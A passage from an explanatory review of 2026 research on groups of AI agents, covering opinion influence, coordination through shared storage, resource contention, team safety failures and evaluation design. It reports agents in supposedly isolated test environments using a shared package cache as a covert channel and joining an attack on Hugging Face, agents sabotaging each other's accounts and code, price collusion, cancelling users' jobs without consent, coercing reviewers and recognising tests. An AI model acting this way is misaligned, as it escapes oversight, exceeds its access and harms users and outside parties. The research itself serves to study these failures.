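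The agents in those groups saw only a list of choices. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that also exchanged reasons. It simulated over 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents running one of four small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. Each community spent eight rounds discussing either a political statement or a mathematics problem with two possible answers. Agents had different expertise or personal profiles, and received messages only from their neighbours in a network. Each message was labelled as friendly or unfriendly.

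In the researchers' model, an agent is under pressure when it disagrees with friendly neighbours, agrees with unfriendly ones or departs from its own leaning, and it tends to change its answer in ways that reduce this pressure. With one answer counted as +1 and the other as −1,

P(agent answers +1) = σ(w₁ × sum of friendly neighbours' answers + w₂ × sum of unfriendly neighbours' answers + own leaning)

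The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated the weights and leanings from the agents' observed changes of opinion. Across the four models and two kinds of question, w₁ was between 0.99 and 3.03, while w₂ was never above 0.73. In six of the eight cases w₂ was positive, so agents moved slightly towards the answers of even unfriendly neighbours. Because agents had little tendency to oppose unfriendly neighbours, the fitted model predicts that communities will tend to agree, and most did move towards agreement. The model also places every community on the side of the threshold where small majorities grow, which fits the finding that opinions started weak and became stronger.

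The researchers scored predictions so that always predicting "no change" would get 50%. The model scored 75% to 86% for the next round, and 61% to 77% when predicting all eight rounds from the initial opinions. In a mixed community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model scored 80% to 82% for the next round and 67% to 70% for the whole run.

The fitted model's advantage over simpler rules varies. For GPT-4o mini on political statements, the fitted model scored 77.2% over the whole run and the best simpler rule scored 64.0%. For Gemma on mathematics, it scored 68.4%, barely more than the 68.3% of a rule that ignores the network and draws every agent towards the group's average. The fitted model is better at predicting what share of communities will end in each way than at predicting how one community will end. Its predicted shares were off by about 3 to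 5 points on average, but real communities with the same agents, question and network often ended differently when the researchers reran them.

Good predictions don't show that the weights measure causal effects. El and colleagues generated the networks and the friendly and unfriendly labels, so these parts of the model have some experimental support. But they didn't set what the neighbours said, and the model doesn't account for the content of messages. They leave for future work a test of whether the model predicts what happens when messages, connections or initial opinions are changed.

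### When influence improves accuracy

If two agents disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the speaker is right. A listener gains when it gives in to a correct speaker and loses when it gives in to an incorrect one:

change in accuracy = q × P(gives in | speaker right) − (1 − q) × P(gives in | speaker wrong)

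Suppose the speaker is right in 30% of disagreements, and the listener gives in 80% of the time when the speaker is right and 60% of the time when the speaker is wrong. The listener can partly tell good arguments from bad ones, but its accuracy in these cases still falls by 18 percentage points because most of the arguments it hears are bad. Whether susceptibility helps or harms the listener therefore depends on the speaker.

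The experiments fit this pattern. In Laustsen and colleagues' study, small models gained more from listening to large ones than large models gained from listening to small ones. Exchanges helped most with sarcasm, where the models' first answers were poor, and generally hurt with positive and negative texts, which are easier. In El and colleagues' communities, majorities on mathematics problems switched from incorrect to correct answers more often than the other way around. But *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which social pressure made agents less accurate even when their peers reasoned well. Political statements have no correct answer for a group to return to, and with three of the four models the communities drifted toward the political right as they talked.

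### Similar training as a common cause

Two agents that run the same model will often give the same answer without exchanging messages, just as the two robots slowed down in the same rain. Counting how often they agree would therefore greatly overstate their influence on each other. The experiments avoid this by comparing the same receiving agent with and without a message, or with different majorities. An operator could make a similar comparison by having each agent record an answer before it reads the others' messages.

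Similar training can still distort the results. El and colleagues found that friendly neighbours with the correct answer had 11% to 17% more weight than those with the wrong one, and they use this to explain why communities became more accurate. But all the agents ran the same model. If that model tends to find the right answer when it reconsiders a problem, agents will move towards their correct neighbours' answers even if they learn nothing from them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to let some agents reconsider without receiving any messages.

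In Laustsen and colleagues' study, two copies of a model could disagree only about texts on which that model sometimes changed its answer on its own, while different models could also disagree about texts on which each was consistent. Same-model and mixed pairs were therefore partly judging different texts, which makes the advantage of large models in same-model pairs hard to interpret.

Similar training also makes a majority less informative. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they are copies that always make the same errors. An agent that judges a majority based only on the number of votes will trust both equally.

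### From short tasks to deployed agents

Most of these experiments are much simpler than the work that companies now give to agents. Laustsen and colleagues studied single exchanges about questions with two answers, using compressed versions of open models. El and colleagues' agents saw only the latest round of messages. The agents in large groups that chose between letters had no correct answer to find, no memory and nothing to gain or lose. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results don't show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

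Smith and colleagues' reviews are closer to real use, with documents, tools and several turns of conversation. But the influencing agents had explicit instructions, so the results show what they can do when told to, and are little evidence of how often they would try on their own. For coercion, the researchers also gave these agents tools for penalising the reviewer, a setup the researchers consider unrealistic for a well-designed system. Some models may have recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved differently.

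It is hard to say whether influence would be stronger or weaker in deployment. An agent that can run the code or look up a record has less need to trust a message, which should weaken deception in particular. But an agent that works for days receives far more messages, and one early mistake can affect everything it does later. Deployed agents also influence each other without messages, by changing files and other resources that other agents use.

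## AI agents that influence each other through a shared environment

Agents that never exchange messages can still coordinate through the traces they leave in a shared environment, as termites do when they build a nest. This is called *stigmergy*. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models coordinate this way without being told that other agents exist.

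In each run, two of the four agents each had half of a calculation. For example, one agent received the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and another received 659838, whose digits add up to 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number. All four agents used the same store for intermediate results, although each agent's instructions described it as part of that agent's workspace.

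With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right product in 49 of 50 runs. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with the same commands, this fell to 0 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 and 0. Only the sharing changed, so the shared store caused the difference. The agents also had to look at the store again after their partner had written to it. Without the instruction to check it again before submitting, an agent read another's entry in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50. Claude Sonnet 5 agents rarely coordinated, whether or not they had this instruction, mostly because they seldom saved anything.

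Agents have also found such channels outside coordination experiments. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Nine agents and two servers

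Agents that read nothing the others have written can also affect each other through a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and chose between two servers, A and B. Server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. The researchers then showed all nine remaining agents a record of a successful request at A. In the final round, A could process six jobs and B two.

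Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their requests to A, so B stood idle and about six jobs finished instead of the possible eight. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

For two of the nine agents, the causal graph looks like this:

record → agent 1's request → crowding at A → agent 2's job

record → agent 2's request → crowding at A → agent 1's job

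The requests resemble each other because the agents run the same model and see the same record. Each request affects whether the other agents' jobs finish, but not what those agents request. If all nine agents choose A, each job has a 6/9 (67%) chance of finishing. If someone forces agent 1 to choose B, its own job is certain to finish, and the chance for each of the other eight rises to 6/8 (75%). Agent 1's choice of A therefore lowers its own chance by 33 percentage points and each other agent's by about 8, and the group finishes one fewer job.

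An agent tested alone would choose A and always succeed. Tests with up to six agents would also show no problem. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of waiting jobs from nine to six, the loss disappeared in both models they tried.

They also found a difference between groups that no single-agent test could detect. They added an unexplained random number to each agent's prompt, giving all nine agents in a group either the same number or different numbers. Both arrangements used the same set of prompts, grouped differently. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol chose A about equally often in both, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions. But groups with the same number finished 5.1 jobs on average, while groups with different numbers finished 7.3 because their members spread out. Gemini improved in the same way, while Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever number it saw.

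If agents can see how busy each server was, their requests also influence the agents' later choices. In a version where neither server failed, 16 agents running GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A. A turned away ten, which all moved to B, and B turned away eight of those, which all went back to A. Without this information, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

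### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, 45 agents received the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent judged which flaws were real and new. The comparison group was a set of independent agents, each assigned to a different part of the code.

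With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the independent agents had to search the core of each project, and about half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core, the coordinated agents found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the two methods complement each other. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, because the coordinated agents could also choose where to search and ran for longer. A cleaner test would run the same 45 agents on the same code with and without the forum.

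Agents that edit the same files depend on each other's work, unlike agents that search for flaws. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents submitted their changes as *pull requests*, which become part of the game only when someone merges them. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

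Assigning roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. The experiment compared models and group sizes but didn't include a single agent building the same game alone, so we can't tell whether working as a group helped or hurt. Keeping to separate files may also be good engineering rather than a sign of poor teamwork.

In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but gives no results for such a forum in this setting.

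Anthropic had three to eight AI sellers with identical wholesale costs compete on price in a simulated market, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this price matching as collusion.

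Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, however, because competing sellers with the same costs and goods should also match, at a price close to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. Copies of one model might also choose the same price without reacting to each other. To test this, a researcher could set one seller's price and see whether the others follow. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a better measure, comparing prices with both the competitive price and the price a monopolist would charge. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language models can keep prices above the competitive level even when their goods are identical, though only in some set-ups.

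In an experiment on conflicting goals, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

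The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Greater capability didn't prevent the fighting, since Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. The agents had incompatible instructions and enough access to shut each other out. The experiment shows how bad such a conflict can get, but Anthropic doesn't describe a version with less access or with advance notice of the other agents, so it's unclear which precaution would prevent one.

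### One agent per user or one for everyone

People who share a resource usually have goals that compete but don't directly contradict each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a *coordinator*, one agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: a shared token budget, a queue for merging code before a release, urgent appointments at a full clinic, and group orders or bookings.

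In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs start automatically and need 288 million in total. Nadia's jobs are for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. If every researcher's agent leaves the jobs running, the budget runs out after about five hours. Nearly all the jobs need fifteen hours, so doing nothing harms everyone. Someone has to cancel jobs, and the budget would then cover all of Nadia's jobs and half the jobs of a third researcher, Viktor.

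The table shows average results as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The team's agents could message each other or comment on each other's code in the merge queue.

| | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Token budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Merge queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the researchers checked whether the final order followed one user's explicit request, such as for only a side dish. The coordinator followed it about twice as often as the team. Teams that couldn't communicate did even worse on these tasks and with the token budget, where they reached only 7% and 2%. But at the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages (81%, compared with 70% in matching runs with messages), perhaps because they could still read shared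 patient notes.

The causes varied by setting. In larger teams with a shared budget, fewer agents ever acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, agents often had the relevant facts but offered an urgent patient a later date or an alternative to an appointment. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but had seen it in only 47% to 67%.

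Each problem had a different remedy. Adding a team lead to the budget teams raised their scores at every team size. With an extra instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight with a lead beat the coordinator. The two structures can't be compared fairly, though, because the lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents who knew the priority order did about as well without a lead as with one. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.

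For orders and bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents respected the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 46% and 30% when the same cases were rerun without the rule. Letting only a lead agent check out was no better.

The difference in results between a coordinator and a team reflects several changes at once. The coordinator receives every request, controls every job and does not represent any one user. The score also favours the coordinator because it measures the group's outcome, while an agent that protects its own user's low-priority jobs may be doing what that user wants.

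### When everyone shares the goal

Teams can do worse than a single agent even when all their members work for the same person. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In the basic version, the programmers couldn't message each other but wrote separate parts of one program in a shared workspace.

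In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. If 28 of 100 patients have sepsis, meeting the 95% target means catching at least 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the two goals conflict. The safety score is the share of cases the program catches.

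Teams running Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers but avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its gap on another.

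Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, where agents that would prevent a harm alone fail to do so in a team. A programmer who writes one part may never run the whole program, or may notice missed cases and leave them to someone else. The researchers used a language model to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered a harm and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each difference in safety remained with these three behaviours held fixed.

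The table shows gains over the basic team in percentage points, averaged across models.

| | Gain on sepsis | Share of the sepsis gain linked to the three behaviours | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent instead of a team** | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| **Group chat** | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| **Safety lead** | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| **Safety document** | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| **Safety lead and document** | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

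The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Using both was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were supposed to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also improved the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams, and adding a safety document improved them further.

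The researchers decided which teams got a remedy, so the gains are causal effects. The shares in the middle column are less certain, because the researchers didn't control which runs included testing or repair:

team structure → testing and repair → safety score

testing and repair ← caution in this run → safety score

If agents are more cautious in some runs, they may both test more and choose a safer program from the start, which would make the share linked to testing and repair too high. The language model that labelled the records also had access to each run's final score, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation. For the news task, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between a single agent and a team, and this share was not statistically significant.

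All the models were versions of Claude. The safety score does not penalize unnecessary treatment, so a program that treats every patient gets a perfect score. The remedies therefore show how to make a team's priorities more like a single agent's, but not how to build a better test for sepsis.

### Testing and designing groups of agents

One proposed evaluation is to change one agent's policy and let the others respond. The safety lead example supports this approach, since giving one programmer in a team of nine a different role raised the sepsis score by 26 points. The pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also support it. Pairs of similar far-sighted sellers kept prices high, and pairing unlike sellers weakened this effect. But neither study separates what the changed agent did itself from how the others reacted. An evaluator could separate them by running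 the test twice, once replaying the others' actions from an earlier run and once letting the others respond freely. Holding the number of predators at 8 isolated the direct effect of hunting in a similar way.

The evaluator should also vary whether the others know of the change in advance, because a pre-policy intervention can have a different effect from a secret one. The case for these additional tests is theoretical. The experiments also lasted hours at most, so they don't show how operators would rewrite their agents' instructions after weeks of dealing with a new competitor. Jaques makes a similar argument about people in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, objecting that safety training treats users as a fixed environment even though they adapt to the model.

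Evaluations should also measure effects on third parties. At the clinic, an urgent patient can get an appointment only if a routine patient loses one, and Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only if the agents also rebooked the routine patient. If the score left out that patient, agents would be rewarded for taking away other people's appointments. Evaluators need each user's outcome as well as the group total. In the token-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Effects on outsiders, such as the company that the OpenAI agents attacked, are harder to include, and none of these experiments measured them.

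Records can help locate influence, but they don't replace interventions. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents cooperate in a simulated game world and asked a language model which actions had made later ones possible. They report that less than a third of the best model's actions contributed to completing a task, but this average score of 0.32 counts every action in a failed task as useless. The model succeeded in 52% of tasks, so about 62% of its actions in successful tasks contributed. Nobody tested the judgements about which actions made others possible by removing an action and running the game again.

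The proposal with the best experimental support is to change what agents can access before deployment. Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages helped, and giving agents separate stores completely ended their influence on each other. It also ended useful cooperation, so the right choice depends on whether the agents are meant to work together. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating and logging shared storage because it is a communication channel even if nobody intended it as one. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an access rule protects only the operations it covers. A ban on messages would not have covered the package cache.

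There is less evidence for changing incentives, for example by charging agents for tokens or queue slots so that taking more than they need becomes costly. None of these experiments changed agents' payoffs in this way, and the closest evidence comes from instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling sellers not to collude pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium and close to cost. An agent that follows such an instruction may not need an incentive, but its owner would have a reason to remove the instruction if high prices were more profitable.

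Thorough testing takes a lot of compute. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with an Opus 5 team processes about 3.4 billion tokens, and the results vary enough between runs that one run is not enough.

### Would better agents or human institutions be enough?

One reply is that these failures come from flaws in individual agents, which better training will remove. The clinic results support this view, because instructions to each agent fixed most of the problem. The high rate of truces with Mythos 5 also supports it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will move beyond elaborate prompts and train agents directly to cooperate.

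Training for cooperation differs from ordinary single-agent alignment, which hasn't reliably carried over to teams. For example, Mythos Preview built a much safer sepsis program alone than as a team. Identical agents are also limited in what they can achieve. If all nine agents in the server example chose independently and followed the best common rule, picking A with probability 0.74, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average instead of 8, because by chance too many or too few would choose A. To finish all eight jobs reliably, the agents need different roles, coordinated assignments or another round to adjust. Training can teach agents to use these arrangements, but someone still has to provide them.

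Another reply is that human institutions already deal with people who share resources and have conflicting goals. Several successful remedies are copies of such institutions, including the safety lead, the written specification and the release manager's list of priorities. But peer review and group chats also come from human workplaces and didn't reliably help, so an institution that works for people still needs testing with agents.

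Institutions may also be too slow for agents that can send millions of requests in a single run, and some depend on features that agents lack. Anthropic argues that reputation and courts restrain people who would otherwise mislead each other, but that an agent may have no reputation to lose. It argues by analogy and did not test a reputation system.

Whether an institution can help also depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents within one organisation, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, and companies that share a platform can agree on access rules and logs. On the open internet, no one has the authority to appoint a lead, and the agents whose behaviour most needs to change may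 belong to someone who benefits from that behaviour.
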